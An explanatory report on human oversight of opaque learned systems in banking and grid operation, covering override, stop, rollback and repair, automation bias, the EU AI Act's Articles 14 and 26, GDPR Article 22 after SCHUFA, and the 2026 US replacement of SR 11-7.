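# Human oversight, rollback and over-reliance on opaque AI systems in regulated, high-stakes uses

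## What is an opaque learned system, and what does it take to oversee or reverse one?

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from rules somebody wrote. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs match past examples, and those numbers then determine how it handles new cases. Banks use learned systems to score loan applicants and spot fraud, and grid operators use them to predict electricity demand. Both work under laws that hold somebody responsible for the result. Taking that responsibility is hard when a system is opaque, meaning that nobody can trace its outputs to reasons a person can check. The usual remedy is to appoint a human overseer, who watches the outputs and steps in when one looks wrong. Whether that helps depends on what the overseer can see and do, and on how much of a mistake anyone can still undo.

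The organisation that builds a system or puts it on the market is its provider, and the organisation that uses it in its own work is its deployer. A bank that builds and uses its own model is both. Automated decisions do not require machine learning. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces privacy rules in the EU's own institutions, and its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers systems that run on predefined rules as well as those that use machine learning. Some of the best-documented failures involved rule-based software.

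### Written rules and fitted numbers

Suppose a bank has a written rule that it refuses small loans to anyone whose debt repayments would exceed 40% of income. A refused applicant can read the rule and dispute the income figure. If the bank lowers the limit to 35%, it can work out beforehand exactly whom the change will affect.

A learned credit-scoring model is trained on the bank's records of past borrowers, which show what the bank knew about each borrower when they applied and whether they repaid. In one common design, the training procedure builds small decision trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether income is above a certain figure or an account is older than a certain age, and ends in a number. For a new applicant, the model adds up the numbers from all the trees and converts the total,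 s, into a probability of default, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The bank then picks a cut-off, say 8%, and refuses everyone above it. The cut-off is a written rule, which the bank can change without changing the model, but the probability is learned. If the model has 500 trees with up to 16 end points each, it holds up to 8,000 fitted numbers, and each refusal depends on the sum of 500 of them.

For credit scoring, banks mainly use tree-based models of this family, according to Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025). *AI's impact on banking* reports on workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks, and warns against generalising from so few. The European Central Bank published the banks' own accounts as an annex, *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025). They describe models that mostly support a human decision, although decisions on small retail loans are often fully automated.

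The second example is a grid operator's demand forecast. Supply and demand on a grid must balance at every moment, so the operator has to predict how much power people will use. A written method might take demand on the same weekday last year and add a set amount for each degree of heat. A learned one fits its numbers to years of records of load, weather and time of day. New England's grid operator, ISO-NE, calls load forecasting the most successful application of machine learning in grid operations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), Texas's operator, ERCOT, describes learned systems that give control-room staff recommendations in real time. Britain's operator, NESO, is still replacing an older predictor through its *Volta* project, because it is concerned that the tool, which relies on historical data and methods, will not cope as the energy mix changes.

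The Canadian utility Hydro-Québec spent five years on research before it began using deep neural networks (learned systems made of many layers of weighted sums) to forecast load in October 2023, the technology news site Verdict reported. During a heatwave on 22 May 2024, one of the utility's models wrongly forecast the usual drop in demand, and an operator had to intervene. That model was the oldest of those the utility had before it adopted neural networks, so its failure isn't evidence against them. But neural networks share this weakness, because any forecast based on past days is least reliable on a day unlike those.

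The two examples differ in how soon anyone finds out that the system was wrong. A forecast for six o'clock can be checked at six o'clock. A loan takes months or years to go bad, and if the bank wrongly refuses an applicant, the error never appears in the repayment records because the applicant has no loan to repay.

### Why nobody can read the model

In a 2016 paper, Jenna Burrell separated three causes of opacity in machine learning that people tend to lump together: secrecy, the reader's lack of training, and the scale of the model.

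The refused applicant usually can't examine the model because the bank keeps it secret. The bank could print all 8,000 numbers but chooses not to, perhaps to protect its investment or to stop people gaming the score. A court or regulator could fix this by ordering disclosure. A loan officer given the same printout still wouldn't understand it, because reading it takes skills that loan officers do not learn. Training would fix that, as would a colleague who could explain it. The bank's own modellers have full access and all the skills, and they can follow any single tree by hand, but they still cannot say, in terms that someone else could check, why 500 trees together rejected this applicant. This problem comes from the model's scale, so neither disclosure nor training solves it. The bank can pick a simpler model or run a second method that explains the output afterwards, though how far to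 trust such explanations is a separate question.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, build on Burrell to distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if someone with enough skill and time could understand it, and opaque in principle if no one can, including its developers. Their main examples are military, but the distinction applies generally. They expect large systems trained on large datasets to be opaque in both ways. They add that firms may retrain a model every few weeks or months, replacing each version before anyone has finished reviewing it.

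Learned systems are not always opaque, and Wood and Rebera allow that small learned models may be transparent. Logistic regression, a decades-old method, learns a single weight for each input, and a patient person can read the result. Singh and colleagues noted in 2025 that it was still unclear whether EU law would count logistic regression as AI. Credit models built from trees are somewhere between transparent and opaque. Most of the banks in the workshops said they could explain theirs in detail, but according to Singh and colleagues, a few seemed to lack full transparency about how some models reached their results. The banks also disagreed about what "explainable" meant.

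### Approving, monitoring, reviewing

People who write about oversight often place the human in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (monitoring and intervening when something looks wrong) or over the loop (reviewing results in aggregate). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the weakness of each. Approval offers the tightest control, but it is slow and becomes rubber-stamping as volume rises. Monitoring preserves speed but depends on attention that fades. Aggregate review can handle any volume but detects harm to individuals late.

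Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find the loop metaphor confusing and offer a better test, which is to ask whether a decision still goes out if the human does nothing. A screen that asks an officer to approve a loan may look almost identical to one that gives the officer sixty seconds to veto it, but if the officer steps away, the first stops every loan and the second lets every loan through. Review is different from both because it can change only later decisions. If a bank holds the day's loans until an evening check, Baum and Laux class that check with live monitoring, even though hours may pass, because the bank can still intervene before any loan takes effect.

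They go further and argue that someone who clicks "approve" on everything is a component of the process, not an overseer of it. That is stricter than ordinary usage, and it seems sensible to keep counting approval as oversight where the approver really judges the case. But their test helps identify very loose uses of the term. The ECB annex records that at some banks the "human in the loop" only explained the credit decision to customers who asked, a role that involves neither approving decisions nor stopping the system.

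The demands of oversight depend on the form it takes. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an effective overseer has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) break this down into working conditions: the overseer must receive the relevant signals, notice them and read them correctly, and then have permission, skill and a workable way to act. For the two example systems, these requirements are roughly as follows.

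| Form of oversight | Information | Time | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each loan | The application itself, the score and the grounds for it | Minutes per case, with a cap on cases per shift | Judging a loan without the score | Freedom to reject the recommendation without penalty |
| Monitoring a live demand forecast | Signals that separate a faulty output from an unusual one | A long enough gap between warning and effect | Knowing how the forecast fails; practice in taking over | Power to correct or halt it on the spot |
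| Reviewing loans afterwards | Logs of what the bank did in each case, and how it turned out | Days or weeks, but soon enough to limit the harm | Statistics as well as lending | Power to order a change to the model, or its withdrawal |

The information column shows why NESO wants its new demand predictor to state a level of uncertainty with each prediction. Without one, a control-room engineer has little basis for telling an unreliable forecast from a reliable one.

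Some systems act too fast for a person to intervene while they are running. Wood and Rebera give the example of high-frequency trading, and Baum and Laux that of a car's emergency braking. Baum and Laux add that a person can still set the thresholds in advance and revise them after seeing how the system behaves. This may be most of the control anyone has over very fast systems.

An overseer can have formal authority to intervene without being able to use it. Sterz and colleagues write of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores whatever the overseer does. Advisers in Poland's employment offices had something close to a pseudo-option. Between 2014 and 2019 the offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had the formal right to override it. According to the EDPS, the advisers had too many cases,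 too little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. An adviser whose manager forbids overrides cannot oversee an algorithm, whether its weights came from data or from officials.

A deployer can use more than one form of oversight. Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers, with one group watching live outputs, another looking for drift across many cases and a third checking compliance with law and contracts. Some banks in the workshops already did something similar with fewer resources, by giving larger and riskier loans more human attention.

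### Override, stop, roll back, repair

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) describes intervention as overriding, suspending or disregarding an output. Other writers add undoing, retraining and redesigning. Lists like these mix together four quite different acts, which an example helps distinguish.

Suppose the bank installs version 8 of its credit model in March. The training data recorded parental leave as unemployment, so version 8 scores returning parents as worse risks than they are. In May, a loan officer sees that the model has recommended refusing a loan to a woman with a steady salary who is back from parental leave, and approves it anyway. This is an override, and it changes only that one decision. The next returning parent will get the same bad score, and their application may go to a less attentive officer or through the automated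 channel, where no officer reviews it.

The bank can also switch the model off with a stop function, which traders and software engineers call a kill switch. Under the checklist, operators should have "stop-the-line" authority over the whole system when they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. Switching the model off stops the good scores as well as the bad ones, so the bank needs a fallback, a manual or simpler process for handling applications, such as officers working by hand or an old points table. According to the ECB, few of the 13 banks had explicit fallback procedures for an AI failure. They relied instead on their regular model risk management, the process by which a bank tests, approves and monitors its models.

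To roll back, the bank reinstalls version 7. Automated scoring resumes, and returning parents are scored as they were before. This works only because version 8 introduced the fault. If the economy had shifted since version 7 was trained, both versions would misjudge applicants and rolling back would not help. The bank must also have kept version 7 and its data feeds in working order, which is harder than it sounds. Banks do have one advantage, since none of the 13 lets a model keep learning after deployment, so each release is a fixed version they can return to.

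None of this helps the parents turned down under version 8 between March and May. To repair the harm, the bank has to find them, decide their cases again, correct anything it passed on to other lenders, and perhaps pay compensation. This requires a log that ties each decision to the model version, the inputs and the final action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that reviewers need a record of actions, not of predictions. Here, a file of scores alone would not show which rejections an officer had already overturned. Some of the damage can't be repaired, because the flat that one couple wanted has gone to another buyer. With the demand forecast, repair may not be possible at all, since no one can now supply the power that was missing at six o'clock yesterday.

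Different people usually hold these four powers. A bank that gives a loan officer an override button has provided only the smallest of them. The officer may also be able to stop the system, but engineers carry out a rollback, and repair takes managers, lawyers and money.

### When trust goes too far

Trusting a system enough to accept nearly all of its outputs can be justified. Suppose a system makes 1,000 loan recommendations, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. A loan officer who cannot tell which are wrong does best to accept them all, because an override picked at random would replace a right answer with a wrong one 19 times out of 20.

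Over-reliance is accepting a system's outputs more often than their accuracy warrants. Suppose a model is right for 95% of applicants overall but only 60% of self-employed applicants, and an officer who studied the accounts would be right for 80% of the self-employed group. An officer who relies on the 95% average and keeps accepting the model's outputs for this group will make 20 fewer correct decisions per 100 than one who studies the accounts.

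Automation bias is the narrower tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, the officer confirms a refusal even though the payslip on the desk shows twice the income that the model used. Sterz and colleagues cite the standard account, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They add that good systems make this bias more likely. When a system is nearly always right, it is rational to focus on other things, and a long run without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness.

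Automation bias is only one cause of over-reliance. The Polish advisers may have known that a classification was wrong and still accepted it. Sterz and colleagues also suggest that staff who have to file a report after each override will make fewer of them. Training officers to resist automation bias would not remove pressure from managers or the burden of reporting.

Some people make the opposite error and override accurate outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much. Gaube and colleagues call the goal "appropriate reliance", which means intervening on the wrong outputs and leaving the right ones alone. A bank cannot tell from its override rate how close it is to that goal. Officers who overturn 2% of recommendations may be catching nearly every error of a very good model, or missing most of the errors of a mediocre one. To find out which, the bank has to know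 what the right decisions were, and it mostly doesn't know this for the applicants it refused.

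## What does European Union law require of human oversight?

Two EU laws set the main requirements. The AI Act of 2024 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to make human oversight possible and deployers to carry it out. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions about people that a machine makes alone, whatever technology it uses.

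### Which uses are high-risk

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Software that only applies rules written by people, such as a fixed limit on debt repayments, usually falls outside this definition.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to be a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU safety law already regulates and an outside body has to assess, such as a lift or medical device. The second is to have a use that appears in the closed list in Annex III. Point 2 of that list covers safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Point 5 includes judging whether individuals are creditworthy, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance.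 Annex III does not list trading algorithms, however much damage they could do.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply these categories to many examples, including the following.

| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes | Point 5 covers creditworthiness |
| Scoring a company for a loan | No | Point 5 covers only individuals |
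| Spotting forged income statements in loan applications | No | Exception for fraud detection |
| Pricing life or health insurance | Yes | Point 5 names both |
| Pricing car insurance | No | Point 5 does not name it |
| Adjusting traffic lights to live traffic | Yes, at a critical operator | Direct effect on road safety |
| Sensing pressure in a drinking-water network | Yes, at a critical operator | Works as a safety component |
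| Forecasting electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |

The fraud exception applies only if the system's main purpose is detecting fraud, but it then holds even when the bank uses the result in its credit assessment. An applicant whom a fraud model wrongly flags can therefore lose a loan because of a system that the Act's oversight rules do not cover. Life and health insurers have no such exception. Systems that look for money laundering are outside point 5 because they do not assess creditworthiness, but they fall within it if a bank links them to its credit scoring.

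The draft sets two conditions for infrastructure. A member state must have designated the operator as a critical entity under a separate EU directive on resilience, and the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The demand forecast fails the second condition, and so does a forecast of grid imbalances, even though the Commission accepts that a malfunction in the latter could affect the grid's stability.

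The Commission's reasoning is weakest on a tool that warns a control room of coming outages. The draft classifies the tool as not high-risk, partly because a wrong warning does not cause an outage. That reasoning covers false alarms but not outages the tool fails to predict. An operator who relies on the warnings may stop looking for trouble that the tool hasn't flagged.

A court could read point 2 more widely. The amended definition of a safety component still includes components whose failure endangers the health and safety of persons or property, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

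### Whether a human in the process changes the category

According to the European Commission, a bank's credit model remains high-risk even if a loan officer signs off on every decision. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. The law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having that oversight cannot exempt a system from the category.

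Human involvement may indirectly help a system qualify for an exemption by showing that the system's own task is minor. Under Article 6(3), a provider may exempt a system on the Annex III list if it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has finished, detects departures from past patterns of decisions, or prepares for an assessment. But a system that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than prepare for an assessment. A system that profiles people can never be exempt. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things like a person's reliability or economic situation, as a personal credit score does.

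The draft is less consistent about electricity. It classes a system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown. It classes a very similar system as not high-risk if a human operator checks the anomalies, because such a system "exists to enrich the decision-making process". Both systems advise a person, so the distinction may lie in how directly the advice affects critical functions. The draft doesn't explain this, and a grid operator could easily conclude that adding a human check is enough to avoid the high-risk classification.

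The final guidelines may settle the point. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance firm Secure Privacy. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still referred to draft guidance on 12 November, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version since then.

### The five abilities in Article 14

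Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. Article 14(4) lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. A loan officer, for instance, would need to know that a model is much less accurate for self-employed applicants than for others. The officer wouldn't need to trace a refusal through the model's 500 decision trees, so an opaque system can meet this requirement.

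Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance in general. This requirement applies particularly to systems that make recommendations for human decisions.

The third ability is to interpret the output correctly, using any interpretation tools available. If the credit model puts an applicant's probability of default at 9%, the officer should understand that about 91 in 100 such applicants would repay, and that the refusal follows from the bank's 8% cut-off. The overseer's ability to interpret the output is separate from the applicant's right to an explanation.

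The overseer must also be able to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This covers single decisions. Article 14(4) does not require the provider to make it possible to return to an earlier version of the system, so a deployer who wants to roll back should ask for that ability in the contract.

Last, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This is fairly simple for credit scoring, because applications can wait. It is harder for the traffic-light system in the table, because cutting the power to the lights at a busy junction isn't safe. A safe state there would have to be something like a fixed timing plan that runs without the AI.

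### What the deployer owes

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. If this rule had applied to Poland's employment offices, managers who banned advisers from overriding the algorithm would have struggled to argue that the advisers had authority.

The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. It must tell people when a system on the Annex III list makes or helps to make decisions about them. Banks can meet the monitoring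 duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law.

Deployers must keep the logs that the system generates automatically for at least six months, if they control those logs. A bank that deleted its lending logs after six months might be unable to find the people it had wrongly refused. Financial services law may require longer retention.

A deployer takes on the provider's heavier duties as well as its own if it puts its brand on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). A bank that asks an off-the-shelf chatbot to judge whether people can repay their loans would take on these duties.

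### Whether awareness of automation bias is enough

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act mentions. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that they know of no earlier EU law that names one. They object that the Act requires only awareness of the bias, and that it places this duty on the provider although many of its causes lie with the deployer.

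Research links automation bias to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, interface design, and accountability for decisions. The provider controls the interface and the instructions. The deployer controls the workload, the training and most of the other factors, but Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat their duty as one of merely notifying people. For example, a manual could warn loan officers that people tend to trust machines too much, but an officer with ninety seconds per application might agree with the warning and still keep accepting the model's recommendations.

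The same gap affects classification, because whether a system's design encourages over-reliance plays no part in deciding if it is high-risk. A provider may exempt a system under Article 6(3) based on its own assessment that the system only supports a human. If the human in fact defers to the system, the Article 14 duty to enable awareness of automation bias still does not apply, because it covers only high-risk systems.

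Enforcement would be difficult too, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision does not prove that bias caused it. An investigator would need to compare many decisions with the right ones, and people often disagree about which those are. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider treats a result as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, the women's rate is 75% of the men's and fails the test. The employer may still judge the process fair, and discrimination law does not bind anyone to the provider's threshold. Laux and Ruschemeier think the most practical evidence would come from experts who review the conditions of oversight, for example by checking the time stamps on decisions.

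The best reply is that Article 14 requires more than awareness, since people must be able to oversee the system effectively, and Article 26 requires competence, training, authority and support. Together, these provisions can cover a badly designed screen or an impossible caseload without naming either, and Laux and Ruschemeier themselves favour a similar reading. Legislators also had reason not to go into detail. Researchers have not settled what causes automation bias or what reduces it, and what works at a loan desk may be wrong for a control room. A blunt order to reduce the bias could lead providers to make overseers distrust good outputs and overturn correct decisions, harming the people those decisions concerned. Technical standards are easier to revise than a statute. Laux and Ruschemeier want them to refer to current research, and a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is in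 draft.

This reply is convincing about the lack of detail, but less so about the division of responsibility. A deployer can easily record the caseloads and time per decision that an expert would need. The Act could have required these records without taking a position on the psychology. The duty to deal with workload depends on a broad reading of "support" that no court has yet confirmed.

### When the system itself is at fault

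Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the Act does not require a fallback in every case.

The article also deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, if a lender retrains its model only on the loans it granted, the model may keep refusing people like those it wrongly refused before. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk in systems that "continue to learn" after release. The banks in the ECB's workshops instead replace one fixed version with another from time to time. This can produce the same loop more slowly, but the article's wording may not cover it.

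If a provider has reason to think that its system breaches the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and to inform the deployers concerned. Withdrawing a system means stopping further copies from reaching the market, which leaves existing customers' copies running. Recalling it means getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Reinstalling an earlier version could count as a correction if that version complies with the Act. Article 20 does not require anyone to reopen decisions that the faulty version has already influenced.

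Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. They usually have 15 days from learning of the incident, but only 10 if someone has died and 2 if critical infrastructure has been seriously and irreversibly disrupted. The first report may be incomplete. While investigating, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A provider that expects to roll back quickly should therefore keep a copy of the faulty version.

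The word "irreversible" makes the infrastructure category narrow. A blackout that engineers end within hours might not qualify, unless it also killed or seriously injured someone or seriously harmed property or the environment. Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights also count as serious incidents, so a credit model that gave parents worse scores after parental leave could require a report even without a visible breakdown.

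### When these duties begin

The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force six days before that, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The new dates apply even if the remaining standards are not ready.

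Many systems already in use may be exempt for longer. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system that is on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could install a credit model in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting Article 14. How long such a model stays exempt will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

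Until then the Act requires little human oversight from deployers. Its bans on certain practices already apply, as do some duties to tell people about AI-generated content. Article 4 also requires all deployers to take measures to support the development of their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge they need to use AI competently. Deployers no longer have to show that staff reached any particular standard, because the amendment removed the original duty to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The GDPR and sector rules for banks and infrastructure continue to apply.

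### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example. Such decisions are lawful if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. An employee who can explain the refusal but not change it does not meet the requirement for human intervention.

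A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by placing an employee between the score and the decision. The Court of Justice's December 2023 judgment in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) made this much harder. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores and supplies them to lenders. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

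The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges also saw that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the lender making the decision could not explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would not have made a decision.

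The relevant question after *SCHUFA* is how much the score determines the outcome. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment as covering even cases where the employee has real power to decide otherwise. Suppose 1,000 applicants fall below a lender's cut-off and its officers approve four of them. The officers could have approved any of the others, but the score determined those 996 refusals unless the officers reached them by their own assessment. This is true whether the officers were careless or the model was excellent. A low override rate can therefore be good evidence that the score is determining the outcomes.

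The court did not say how strong the reliance has to be. The case concerned an agency that supplied scores to others. If a bank scores its own applicants, the question is whether the bank's decision was solely automated. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, it is still unclear how much human involvement is enough to keep a decision from being solely automated, and an outsider can rarely prove who really decided.

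Complying with the AI Act does not guarantee compliance with the GDPR, or vice versa. Laux and Ruschemeier think SCHUFA's scoring system probably isn't an AI system under the AI Act, yet Article 22 of the GDPR covers its scores. A deployer could also train its overseers, warn them about automation bias and give them full authority to override the system, but still be making automated decisions under the GDPR because the overseers nearly always follow the score.

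Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed wording that would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision instead. The proposal is part of a wider package. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that national governments agreed a negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026. On 24 November, the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported that negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament adopted its own position. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

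## What do the rules for banks, markets and infrastructure require?

The AI Act's main duties will not take effect for more than a year, but banks, brokers and grid operators already work under sector rules, most of which treat software trained on data the same as software written by programmers. Bank supervisors rely on people to examine a model before and during its use. Market regulators also require automatic limits that block an order regardless of human judgment. For infrastructure, most of what agencies have published about AI is advice.

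### How a bank keeps a model under control

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known by its Federal Reserve reference number, SR 11-7, set the standard form of model risk management. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. Both agencies withdrew it in April 2026, but banks had spent fifteen years building departments around it, and its replacement keeps the main steps. The credit model from the earlier example, whose version 8 treated parental leave as unemployment, would go through those steps roughly as follows.

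The bank starts with an inventory of its models, because it can't manage a model it has forgotten about. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), called for a list of models in use, under development or recently retired. A useful entry for the credit model would name its owner, its purpose, its data sources and any other models that use its scores. Those links matter because one bad data source can cause errors in several models at once, and SR 11-7 called for banks to consider the combined risk as well as each model's own.

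Validation usually comes before first use. Validators check whether the model's design, data and assumptions suit its purpose, which the guidance calls conceptual soundness. Someone who asked how the training data recorded parental leave would find the fault in version 8 during this check, without running the model. Validators also compare the model's outputs with real outcomes. In a back-test, they run the model on loans from a period its developers did not use and see whether the predicted defaults match the actual ones.

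A back-test can easily miss this kind of fault. Suppose the validators run version 8 on 100,000 past borrowers, 1,000 of whom had recently returned from parental leave. The model predicts that 10% of the returning parents and 4% of everyone else will default, but in fact 4% of each group did. In total it predicts 4,060 defaults when there were 4,000, an error of 1.5%, which would be unlikely to delay a release. The validators would find the fault only if they tested returning parents separately.

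SR 11-7 therefore asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get the model changed. This takes incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the release date has the wrong incentive, and a junior analyst whom the lending department ignores has no influence. The model's users are a poor substitute because, as the Federal Reserve and OCC pointed out, they rarely question results that favour them and concentrate on whatever affects their own measured performance. A lending manager with a sales target will complain about a model that turns away too many customers overall, but turning away 1,000 returning parents may not affect the target.

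The 2011 letter, SR 11-7, asked banks to keep monitoring models after release. They were to review each model at least once a year, and to adjust or rebuild it if its results kept falling outside limits the bank had set beforehand. The letter also asked banks to analyse overrides. If staff often overrule a model, or if their overrides keep improving on its results, the model probably needs work. Analysing the loan officer's override, which approved the returning mother's loan, could have led the bank to the fault in version 8.

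The bank can also limit a model's use. It might avoid using the credit model for self-employed applicants, require a matching result from a second model, or add a safety margin to the predicted risk. These limits are useful because the bank may otherwise have to trust the model fully or switch it off.

These steps examine the model as a whole, mainly to protect the bank. None of them requires anyone to explain why a particular borrower was refused. Separate law covers the reasons given to refused borrowers.

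### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
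| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | Only complex methods; rule-based software without such theory is out |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the guidance |
| Risk to manage | Adverse consequences, including harm to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Review | At least once a year | As often as the model and its use call for |
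| Validators | Generally staff with no part in building or using the model | Rigour counts for more than organisational structure |
| Documentation | Enough for an outsider to understand how the model operates | "Adequate" |
| Inventory | Models in use, in development or recently retired | Models in use or in development |

The guidance still covers the bank's credit model, because the agencies kept AI that is neither generative nor agentic within its scope. Generative AI produces text, images or code, and agentic AI carries out tasks through a series of actions with little human direction. The guidance does not cover a fixed rule on debt repayments, although a mistake in such a rule can cause just as many people to be refused credit.

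Several of the changes make it easier for banks to use opaque models. A bank that finds it impractical to evaluate a model's theoretical construction may instead use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. It no longer has to aim for documentation from which an outsider could understand how the model operates. That aim was perhaps never realistic for a model with thousands of fitted numbers, but it was one of the few that encouraged banks to choose simpler designs. The shorter inventory also makes rollback harder, since the version to reinstall will be a retired one.

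The new guidance also drops the old guidance's discussion of overrides, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Banks may still analyse overrides, but supervisors no longer tell them to, even though override records are among the few ways loan officers' knowledge of individual applicants reaches the people who maintain the model.

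The change in enforcement may have the widest effect. The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with the 2026 guidance, though a footnote keeps their power to act against breaches of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor model risk management. An examiner who finds that nobody validated version 8 therefore cannot criticise the bank for that alone, and has to show that its conduct was unsafe or unsound, or broke a law.

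The agencies had reasons for loosening the guidance. According to Orrick, industry feedback and the OCC's own comments suggested that examiners and banks had applied SR 11-7 more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. In 2025 the OCC had already told community banks that the old guidance did not require them to validate models every year. A small lender with one simple purchased model may well have better uses for the money it would spend on yearly validation.

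American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* warns banks not to read too much into the new freedom. The GAO, Congress's audit office, once concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule for the purposes of congressional review, whatever its label, and the piece predicts that examiners will keep asking how banks test and challenge their systems. That seems likely at the largest banks, which also have their own money at stake. The greater danger develops slowly, because a bank that cuts its validation staff to save money may hear no objection until a model has caused visible losses, and wrongful refusals rarely cause such losses.

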